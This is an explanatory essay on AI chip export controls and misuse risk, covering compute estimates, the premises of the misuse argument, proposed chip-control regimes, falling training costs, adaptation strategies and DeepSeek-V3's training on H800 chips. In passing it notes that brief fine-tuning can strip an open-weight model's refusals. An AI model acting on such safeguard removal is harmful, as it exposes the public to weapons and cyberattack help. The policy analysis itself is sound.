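# Chip exports and the spread of dangerous AI models

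## How chip exports could lead to misuse: the argument and its terms

AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to build large AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale abroad, especially to China, and has rewritten the rules several times. Most of the debate about these rules concerns rivalry between the two countries, but some of it concerns misuse. If many buyers can get these chips, more people may be able to build and run models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and some of them may skip the precautions that leading laboratories take.

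### From chips to a model

A language model is a long series of calculations that use billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, a developer feeds it text split into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, which is called inference, and can also alter it. A model is open-weight when its maker lets anyone download the file.

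The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, its training compute. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. A rule of thumb that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To make one guess, the chips pass a token through the whole model, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP per parameter. To learn from the guess, they then work backwards through the model and compute how much each weight contributed to the error. By the reckoning in *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023), this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. That adds 4 FLOP per parameter and makes 6 for every token. Running a finished model takes only the forward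 pass:

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Both formulas are approximations. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller version, with an extra term that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, in which case only those weights count. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a bigger model must use less training text, and this trade-off is the main subject of *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024).

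Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 has a total processing performance (TPP, the measure of chip power in US export rules) of about 15,800. TPP is speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so at the 16 bits common in training, an H100 does at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. This example assumes that the chip reaches 40 percent of that speed in training and, because moving data slows it down, 4 percent when generating text. The table leaves out memory limits, which would make some of these jobs harder on a single server.

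| Job | Compute | On 8 chips (one server) | On 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 59 years | 87 days |
| Train it further on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 FLOP | 5 hours | about a minute |
| Have it write a billion tokens | 2 × 10^20 FLOP | 7 days | 42 minutes |

Chips let their owner train a model, alter an existing one, or run many copies of one. Altering a model takes far less compute than training one because it uses far fewer tokens, at the same 6 operations per parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this rule for both stages. A few hours of further training can remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. Running copies takes more compute than altering a model but less than training one. One server is enough for a person who wants advice, while an operation that runs thousands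 of copies to search for software flaws needs a large part of a data centre.

It also matters who owns the chips. A state can pay for a large cluster and may want offensive tools for its own use. A company trains models to sell them, or releases the weights to win users. Terrorists, criminals or a single person with a grievance can seldom buy, house and power thousands of chips, and would mostly use a dangerous model that someone else had trained. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "rogue actors" for both terrorist groups and small pariah states, although a pariah state might well set up a training cluster and a terrorist cell almost certainly would not.

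### Five premises

The most direct statement of the misuse argument comes from a guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). Its author warns that mass exports could widen the pool of actors able to train and run hazardous models, of a kind that leading laboratories hold back until they have guardrails in place. That is a compact sentence with several claims folded into it, and each of them can fail separately:

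1. The compute premise: some dangerous capabilities first appear only in models that took a great deal of compute to train. A dangerous capability is an ability that would materially help someone cause mass harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or developing a pathogen.
2. The bottleneck premise: for some actors, a lack of chips is what stops them from making such a model.
3. The safeguards premise: some of these actors would use or release the model without adequate safeguards, meaning trained refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on who the user is.
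4. The harm premise: the model would then reach people willing to do harm, or its developer would do harm with it.
5. The no-other-route premise: these actors could not have got the same capability as soon in some other way.

All five must hold for the same chain of people. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a one-in-three chance of holding. They are probably not independent, and some make others less likely. The actors for whom chips are the main obstacle are rich and organised, and they have a lot to lose from a pandemic or a collapse of the banking system. Those who might welcome such disasters usually lack money, engineers and electricity as well as chips. A model could pass from the first group to the second if a company published its weights, a thief stole them, or a state gave them to a proxy. Without such a transfer,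 the argument applies only to states and companies that would do the harm themselves.

The compute premise has good general support. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests, and steady improvement across fifteen orders of magnitude. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that more than a decade of evidence supports such scaling laws. But these findings concern general ability and do not establish how much compute a model needs before it can, for example, break into a power company's network. The word "first" in the premise also matters, since the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Anthropic itself expects this, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

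The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that a laboratory needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips to develop a frontier model, meaning one with the highest general capability of the day. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times that of GPT-2. Another ten-thousandfold increase by 2030 would take tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent, and about 5 gigawatts of power. Such figures show that a lack of chips stops most actors from training at the frontier. But most of these actors would also lack the money and electricity, so the bottleneck premise is about a fairly short list of buyers who have everything except the chips.

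Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many developers can build powerful AI, whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards each developer puts in place and how they test the model. More developers means more chances for one to be careless. Open-weight models are especially difficult to safeguard because users can remove the protections, nobody can monitor what those users do, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

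The harm premise depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers do in the two areas that worry them most. A pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a treatment. Power and water systems run for years on unpatched software, sometimes because the operator cannot switch them off and sometimes because the supplier has gone out of business. They make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, where defenders can keep up. A model that is good at finding software flaws could therefore be a net benefit to browser makers but a serious problem for a water company.

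The no-other-route premise looks like the weakest of the five. An actor without chips can download an open-weight model, steal a closed one, rent chips in somebody else's data centre (remote access), or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei conceded that distillation needs far less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Even a few months' delay may be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues think that denying actors chips and weights gives societies time to become harder to hurt, not permanent protection. On that reading, the value of a chip control depends on both the length of the delay and how much defenders get done in it, so a government that uses the time badly gets little from the control.

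### Who makes the argument, and what they propose

The misuse argument is usually made alongside other arguments. In its 2023 paper, CNAS mainly aimed to keep Chinese laboratories from matching American ones and treated preventing misuse as a further benefit. It named weapons-related biology and chemistry and autonomous hacking as the capabilities to worry about, and added that measures against smuggling to China would also protect the supply of chips from "rogue states and dangerous non-state actors".

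Hendrycks and colleagues treat deterring rival powers, competing with them, and keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors as separate parts of their strategy, and they place chip controls mainly in the last. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move, and inspectors would compare the chips on site with the declared inventory. New firmware, the code closest to the hardware, would let a chip estimate its position from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose rules for guarding model weights and screening users, because they do not expect chip controls to be enough.

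They also hope China would do the same with its own chips. Their precedent is the American programme that helped secure nuclear and chemical material in Russia after the Soviet collapse. The United States paid for it out of self-interest, because unsecured uranium threatened everybody.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, goes further towards a treaty. He models his proposal on how nuclear technology is governed: the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports to states that have not accepted them. An International AI Agency would set and monitor safety standards for the largest training runs. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state for as long as it did not meet those standards. The agreement would come in four phases, beginning with a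 registry of chips, which could start with reports from just six companies, followed by audits of the chain of custody, then security features on the chips, and finally the withholding of chips from non-members.

Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", places that would attract careless developers much as tax havens attract money. This version of the misuse argument has little to do with China, and it applies to a friendly country with lax rules as much as to an adversary. He acknowledges that the scheme would reward smuggling, home-grown chip industries and methods that need less compute. It would also divide states into those with permission and those without, an old complaint about the nuclear treaty, and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. The case for the scheme would be much weaker if capability stopped depending so heavily on compute,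 or if developers learned to spread training across many scattered sites.

Amodei, the best-known advocate in 2026, mixes the two arguments. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI and proposed that the industry slow down. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The reason he gave there was national: a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" (KNBA, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). His November essay again calls for maintaining export controls.

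Amodei had set out his priorities more exactly in the July statement. His primary concern there is that authoritarian governments build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. His secondary concern is misuse for cyber or biological attacks, together with models that do not behave as their makers intend. He wrote that chip controls are the most direct answer to the first concern and help "indirectly" with the second, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused the company of lobbying to hold those developers back, an accusation Amodei denies.

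The word "indirectly" is fair, because the two arguments depend on different things. The argument about national advantage depends on the gap between two countries, and every chip sold to the rival narrows that gap a little, whether the chip is used in a weapons laboratory or by a shopping site. The misuse argument depends on whether any developer, including one in a friendly country, builds a dangerously capable model and then lets it spread. A secret model held by the Chinese army could be a disaster for American strategy without ever reaching a terrorist. An American company that published the weights of a model able to design pathogens would create the opposite situation, and no export rule for chips would have prevented it.

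Mixing the two also creates a practical problem. China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay by complaining about fearmongering and confrontation. In an interview with KNBA, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute. Hendrycks and colleagues need Beijing to guard its own chips against third parties, and Beijing has less reason to help if it sees the whole system as a way to hold China down.

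### How far chips resemble uranium

Comparisons with nuclear material are common throughout this literature. In January 2026 Amodei likened selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI chips to China is 'crazy'*). That comparison is overstated, because a chip is at most an input, and most of the five premises must still hold after the sale for any harm to follow. Uranium is the better comparison, and it holds up well in some respects.

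Chips are physical objects, and they come from very few places. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the international list of nuclear-related exports, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. Inspectors can also count chips. CNAS calculated how many random checks it would take to notice a large theft, using the formula ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S), where p is the confidence wanted, N the number of missing chips and S the number in the world. With a million controlled chips, 229 checks give a 90 percent chance of noticing that 10,000 are missing. If only 100 are missing, the same formula gives about 23,000 checks. Counting can therefore help catch someone assembling a training cluster, but it is little use against someone who wants only a server or two to run or alter an existing model.

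Unlike uranium, a chip does not show whether its use is peaceful. Most power reactors burn uranium with 3 to 5 percent of the fissile isotope, while a weapon typically takes around 90 percent, so an inspector with the right instrument can tell the two apart. An H100 used to answer customers' questions is identical to one used to train a model to write malware. Chips also improve quickly, and CNAS put the doubling time for performance per dollar at roughly two years. Belfield finds this somewhat reassuring, because a stockpile soon goes out of date and buyers have to keep coming back. That applies to a company that wants to stay at the frontier, but much less to an actor who only wants to reach one fixed level of danger. Old chips go on working and the compute needed to reach that level falls each year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is set by physics and is not expected to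 halve.

AI models differ from nuclear weapons most in how easily they can be copied. Each new bomb needs its own fissile material, but a model needs its training compute only once, and after that a copy takes only a download. Hendrycks and colleagues call published weights "irreversibly proliferated", and they think the public release of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower. After a release, chip controls can limit how many copies someone runs at a time, but they cannot bring the capability back under control. Preventing release therefore requires a system that never fails, which is harder to build than one that only has to keep most uranium secure.

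### The case for selling

Many people in government and industry reject the basis of the argument. They see AI chips as commercial goods with overwhelmingly ordinary uses, and think their spread does more good than harm. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, equated winning the AI race with market share, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American chips, models and standards together so that other countries would not build on a rival's. Sacks warned that China would otherwise supply much of the developing world with Huawei chips and DeepSeek models. Nvidia argues that a ban pushes China to develop its own chips. If those chips can replace American ones, the no-other-route premise fails for the largest buyer. AI Frontiers disputed this for the near term, since Huawei's output in 2025 did not meet even Chinese demand. In July 2026 the heads of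 Nvidia and Microsoft signed a letter supporting open models, which argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. If that is right, the harm premise fails in most cases. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access favours attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. He would test models before their release rather than assume either answer.

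## The falling cost of a given capability

Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, so chip controls can delay a buyer but rarely keep the buyer from that capability permanently. How long the delay lasts depends on how much the controls raise the buyer's costs and how fast those costs fall.

### A model of falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the cost of training into two conversions. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and operations buy performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

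b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money an actor invests, b is the training compute it buys, and p is the performance of the finished model, such as its accuracy on a test. Pilz and colleagues call the whole conversion from dollars to performance compute efficiency. Both steps in the conversion improve over time. Chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5, a fall of almost fourfold a year.

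When compute efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). Those already training models also get more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

If a capability first appears in a $100 million training run and its cost then falls threefold a year, a company that can spend $10 million reaches it after 2.1 years, and a university group with $100,000 after 6.3 years. By then, the original developer's $100 million buys what would have cost $100 billion at the start. This is why large investors keep reaching new capabilities first. Some abilities appear abruptly once performance passes a threshold, and the largest investor is then the only one to have them for a while.

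The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that actors use only models they trained themselves. In practice the leaders have raised their budgets faster than anyone else and kept some of their advances secret, which widens the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. Publishing a model's weights narrows the gap, because it gives everyone the capability at once.

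The rule that danger appears first in the largest models has an exception. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used at about the same time. On the assumptions of the earlier table, one modern eight-chip server could do that much computation in about nine hours, so a control on large clusters would not stop someone from training a similar tool. Pilz and colleagues, in the shorter version published in 2025, warn that such tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

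For most dangers, the hope is that companies with the best models can use their lead for defence. They can look for software flaws before attackers with weaker models do, and even when their models are hardly better than an attacker's, they can run many more copies. This fails where a capability favours attackers. For example, a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

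For such cases, Pilz and colleagues want governments to act before the capability spreads. Leading developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, tell governments what they find, and share the weights only with responsible researchers. Governments would monitor the largest computing clusters, control laboratory equipment, and have sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Governments would also prepare legal powers to restrict the worst capabilities, up to a moratorium on particular areas of research.

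### How long a restriction delays an actor

The model can be extended to an export restriction with a little algebra. Suppose a capability costs C dollars when it first appears and the cost falls by a factor g each year. After t years it costs C / g^t. An actor with a budget of B dollars can afford it when that figure has fallen to B, which happens after

t = ln(C / B) / ln g

Now suppose the restriction multiplies this actor's cost by k, because the actor has to pay smugglers, use worse chips or rent at a premium. The C becomes kC, and subtracting the old waiting time from the new one leaves

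delay = ln k / ln g

If costs fall threefold a year (g = 3), a restriction that triples the actor's cost delays the actor by one year, and one that multiplies it by ten causes a delay of about 2.1 years. If costs fall tenfold a year, the tenfold restriction causes a delay of only one year. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of k, doubling the delay requires squaring k. In the threefold case, a two-year delay requires multiplying the actor's cost by nine, and a four-year delay requires multiplying it by 81.

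This is an illustration, not a forecast. The budget B drops out of the formula only for actors who would have had to wait anyway. If a state has $500 million to spend on a capability that costs $100 million, tripling the cost does not delay it at all. Multiplying the cost by ten, with g = 3, delays it by about eight months, compared with 25 months for a poorer actor that would have had to wait anyway. The same restriction therefore has the least effect on the rich buyers who were most likely to train such a model early.

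Chips are also only part of the cost. If they make up half of an actor's expenses, tripling their price only doubles the total. Training also needs good data and skilled engineers. An actor without them may be held back for years however many chips it owns, and chip controls would not delay it further.

A hard limit on supply can restrict an actor much more than a higher price, because the actor cannot overcome it by spending more. On the earlier assumptions, an actor who can obtain only 2,000 H100s gets about 6 × 10^24 FLOP from them in 87 days. If a capability initially requires a hundred times as much compute, the actor has to run the chips for much longer or wait for algorithms to become a hundred times more efficient. The wait is 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and two years if it improves tenfold.

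A rule that holds a buyer to one generation of chips slows the fall in the cost of a capability without raising the initial cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives improvement rates of about 1.3 times a year for hardware and 3 times a year for algorithms. At those rates, the cost falls by a factor of about 3.9 a year for a buyer who can upgrade chips and 3 a year for one who can't. If the capability initially costs a hundred times the buyer's budget, the buyer waits 3.4 years with upgrades and 4.2 years without them.

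### How fast the cost falls

The analysis now depends on g, which nobody knows well. The most quoted figure is threefold a year, from a 2024 study of language models by the research group Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, also from 2024 work. Newer estimates are mostly higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They estimated the effect of compute alone from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods and data. On this scale, better methods and data add 0.297 a year at fixed compute, while multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297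 / 0.168), or about six, each year. But the first two Llama families imply a factor of four or five, and the third implies twenty. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50.

Anson Ho, the lead author, gave a higher estimate in February 2026. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He acknowledged that his best guess could easily change. Unlike most earlier estimates, his includes the training that follows the main run, such as the kind that teaches models to reason at length.

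The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, has published a still higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its sixtyfold rate by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, which is a sensible way to measure how followers catch up. But the rate depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and Ho lists the author's overall guess as twentyfold.

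At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual innovations by experiment and could account for a gain of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. It left out most improvements in data and everything since 2023. The table applies the delay formula to these rates.

| Estimate | g | Delay if cost triples | Delay if cost rises tenfold |
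|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 18 months | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60 | 3 months | 7 months |

These rates are for compute, so the dollar cost falls somewhat faster, and the delays are shorter, for an actor who can also buy each new generation of chips. The rates are also based on models that predate most 2026 releases.

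Part of the disagreement is about distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models because they want to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and the teacher's compute could distort that relationship. For misuse, it makes more sense to include them, because a follower can benefit from a teacher that someone else trained. The relevant g for a follower is therefore probably nearer the top of the range than the bottom. But distillation only helps a follower reach a level that someone else has already reached, and only while the follower has access to the stronger model's outputs.

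The price of using AI is separate from the cost of training it and does not belong in the delay formula. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of having a finished model reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the same kind of cost fell five- to tenfold a year and attributed only about threefold to better algorithms, with the remainder coming from competition and cheaper hardware. A price war between AI companies helps someone who already has access to a dangerous model, because the same money runs more copies, but it does not help an actor without chips train one.

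### Who gets the gains

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that a better algorithm can help a large developer more than a small one, which a single g for everyone doesn't account for. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Most of the smaller innovations they tested gave the same modest gain at every size.

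Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, all the innovations since 2012 together give a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from two changes: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same years is only about 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year. They conclude that progress in algorithms has mostly benefited developers with a lot of compute. If so, denying chips to an actor also denies it much of the benefit of new algorithms, and the delay is longer than a single g implies.

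It is unclear how much this finding matters for chip exports. The "small" developers in the comparison use 10^16 FLOP, which takes one H100 about half a minute, so they are far smaller than anyone who could train a dangerous language model. An actor with 2,000 chips is well above the scale at which Transformers start to help. The finding would strengthen the case for export controls if newer methods also worked better at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^24, but nobody has published an experiment that large. The existing result is itself an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude from models with under 30 million parameters. Ho suspects that better data explains much of recent progress, since capabilities rose during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

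Chips also matter for finding new methods. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, sorted past advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a great deal of compute. On a model of 165 million parameters, three advances of the first kind together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The Transformer is of the second kind, and published estimates put its saving at a factor of ten to fifty at large scale. A laboratory with few chips might test an idea of the second kind, see no benefit and drop it. Josephson therefore expects export controls to slow the discovery of major advances without stopping progress, and notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 got its efficiency mainly from methods that work best at scale.

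This is a reason to think that export controls slow a rival at the frontier. It is a weaker reason to think they limit misuse, because a follower can read about a method that someone else used compute to discover. Keeping methods secret would then matter as much as controlling chips.

### Will small budgets catch up?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT, argues that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if they keep spending more (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026). It compares two developers who both start with $1,000. One raises its budget 3.6-fold every year, while the other, the "meek" one, keeps its budget at $1,000. The bigger spender pulls well ahead at first, but the gap later narrows because each further multiplication of compute brings a smaller improvement.

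The argument depends on the shape of the scaling curve. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls with compute C roughly as

loss = E + A / C^α

where E is an error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants. Better chips and algorithms multiply both developers' effective compute by g each year, and the leader's growing budget multiplies it by a further s. The gap in loss after t years is then proportional to

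1 / g^(αt) − 1 / (gs)^(αt)

The gap starts at zero, rises, and eventually falls back towards zero. With g = 4, s = 3.6 and α = 0.154 (a value from the scaling-law literature), it peaks after a little over three years and falls to half its peak after about nine. By then the leader is spending $100 million on a run and the meek developer is still spending $1,000.

On this measure the performance effect fades, because both developers keep improving but approach the same limit. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that where performance has a ceiling, the leaders get stuck near it while smaller actors catch up.

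Loss is a doubtful measure, though. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute and shows no sign of levelling off. A leader whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year then gains about 0.22 units a year on a developer with a fixed budget, roughly two-fifths of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and the gap never closes. A tiny difference in average prediction error may also hide a larger difference on the few tokens that a working exploit depends on. The MIT group doubts that its result holds for models trained on synthetic data, which can go beyond imitating people, or in contests where a slight edge decides the outcome, as it does between an attacker and a defender.

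The meek-models argument also assumes that new algorithms help every budget equally, but Gundlach's own experiments cast doubt on this. And the leading companies are still spending as if scale gives them an advantage. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

The size of the leader's advantage matters less for misuse than this debate suggests. Someone who wants to break into a water company only needs a model that is good enough for the job, even if a better one exists elsewhere. An attacker with a small budget will eventually be able to afford such a model, whether the gap closes or widens. The gap matters to defenders, who want their models to be clearly better than the attacker's. If the MIT group is right, that advantage will not last, and defenders should use it early.

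### Adaptation instead of denial

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments can track the most advanced AI systems by watching a few enormous clusters, which become more conspicuous as they grow. But to keep everyone from getting AI with a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, governments would have to watch smaller and smaller computers as costs fall. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

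Toner wants governments to think instead about the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She would start the buffer even earlier, as soon as people can clearly forecast the capability. During this time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks, pay for vaccines that work against many pathogens, and help power and water companies rework their security. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

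Supporters of chip controls can accept most of this. Toner herself favours limited measures that lengthen the buffer. She thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from using eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many actors can build a world-class cluster. The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how much such a control lengthens the buffer.

The buffer lasts only until the fastest route to the capability opens. If a company publishes an equally capable model six months after the frontier, an attacker who would have needed two more years to train one can use that model instead. Chip controls then help only if they delayed that company. This suggests aiming them at developers who are likely to release capable models without safeguards, and worrying less about whether terrorists can buy chips.

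Toner admits that her plan may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. A high g makes both strategies less effective, because it shortens the delay that a restriction creates and gives a water company no extra time to replace its equipment.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, object more strongly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread and that each fall in cost makes restrictions harder to enforce, so a government that persists will need increasingly draconian powers. Society also comes to depend on restrictions that can fail all at once if someone leaks a model's weights or an adversary learns to train its own. Restricting who can build models also concentrates the market, and a flaw in one widely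 used model then endangers everyone who relies on it, much as worms once spread through Windows computers.

Their alternative is resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and limit the damage. Measures to build it include early-warning systems, protection for researchers who look for flaws, and better AI tools for defenders. They would guard against biological attacks by restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether the attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. In cybersecurity, they think automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, who can run them before releasing the software.

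They apply the argument to chips in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call export controls a modest intervention but doubt that the controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They write that open-weight models and paid access to the leading models put the public at most a few months behind the frontier.

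That last figure combines two kinds of access. A customer who pays for a leading model still faces its refusals and monitoring, while someone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Only the lag of open models behind the leading ones measures how soon an attacker can get a model without safeguards, and that lag depends partly on how many chips the developers of open models can get. The worry about concentration is also a weaker objection to chip controls than to a ban on open models, since a country without its own cluster can still use models trained elsewhere.

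Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that chip controls are brittle is harder to answer. A government that believes its controls are working may put off the dull and expensive job of securing hospitals and power grids, and a cheaper training method could then make the controls ineffective within months. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run, and that many schools, hospitals and small agencies are badly defended today. The remaining dispute is mostly about how long defenders need. Extending their time from two years to three would help a lot if they can finish the urgent work in three, but would only postpone the harm if they need ten or never start.

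## DeepSeek and other open models trained on exported chips

A handful of Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models, so they largely determine how soon an attacker can download a capable model without safeguards. The best known is DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained its early models on American-designed chips, gave the weights away and did little to prevent misuse, so it is the closest real case to what the misuse argument predicts.

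### How DeepSeek trained V3

R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Much of the network consists of small separate parts, known as experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 14.8 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute counts only the active parameters:

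6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier.

The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip hours, or 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Each chip therefore did about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly a third of its maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the maximum is twice as high, so the chips ran at about a sixth of their 8-bit maximum.

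Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. As Amodei explained to the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, those rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the H800's links, so it could legally sell the chip to China until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023.

Slow links matter because a large model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange partial results. If the data arrive late, the chips sit idle. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that hid almost all of the delay by having the chips work on one batch of text while the data for another were in transit. Amodei said Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could find ways to train models despite slower links. DeepSeek needed some clever engineering to work around the 2022 limit, but it still trained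 a strong model.

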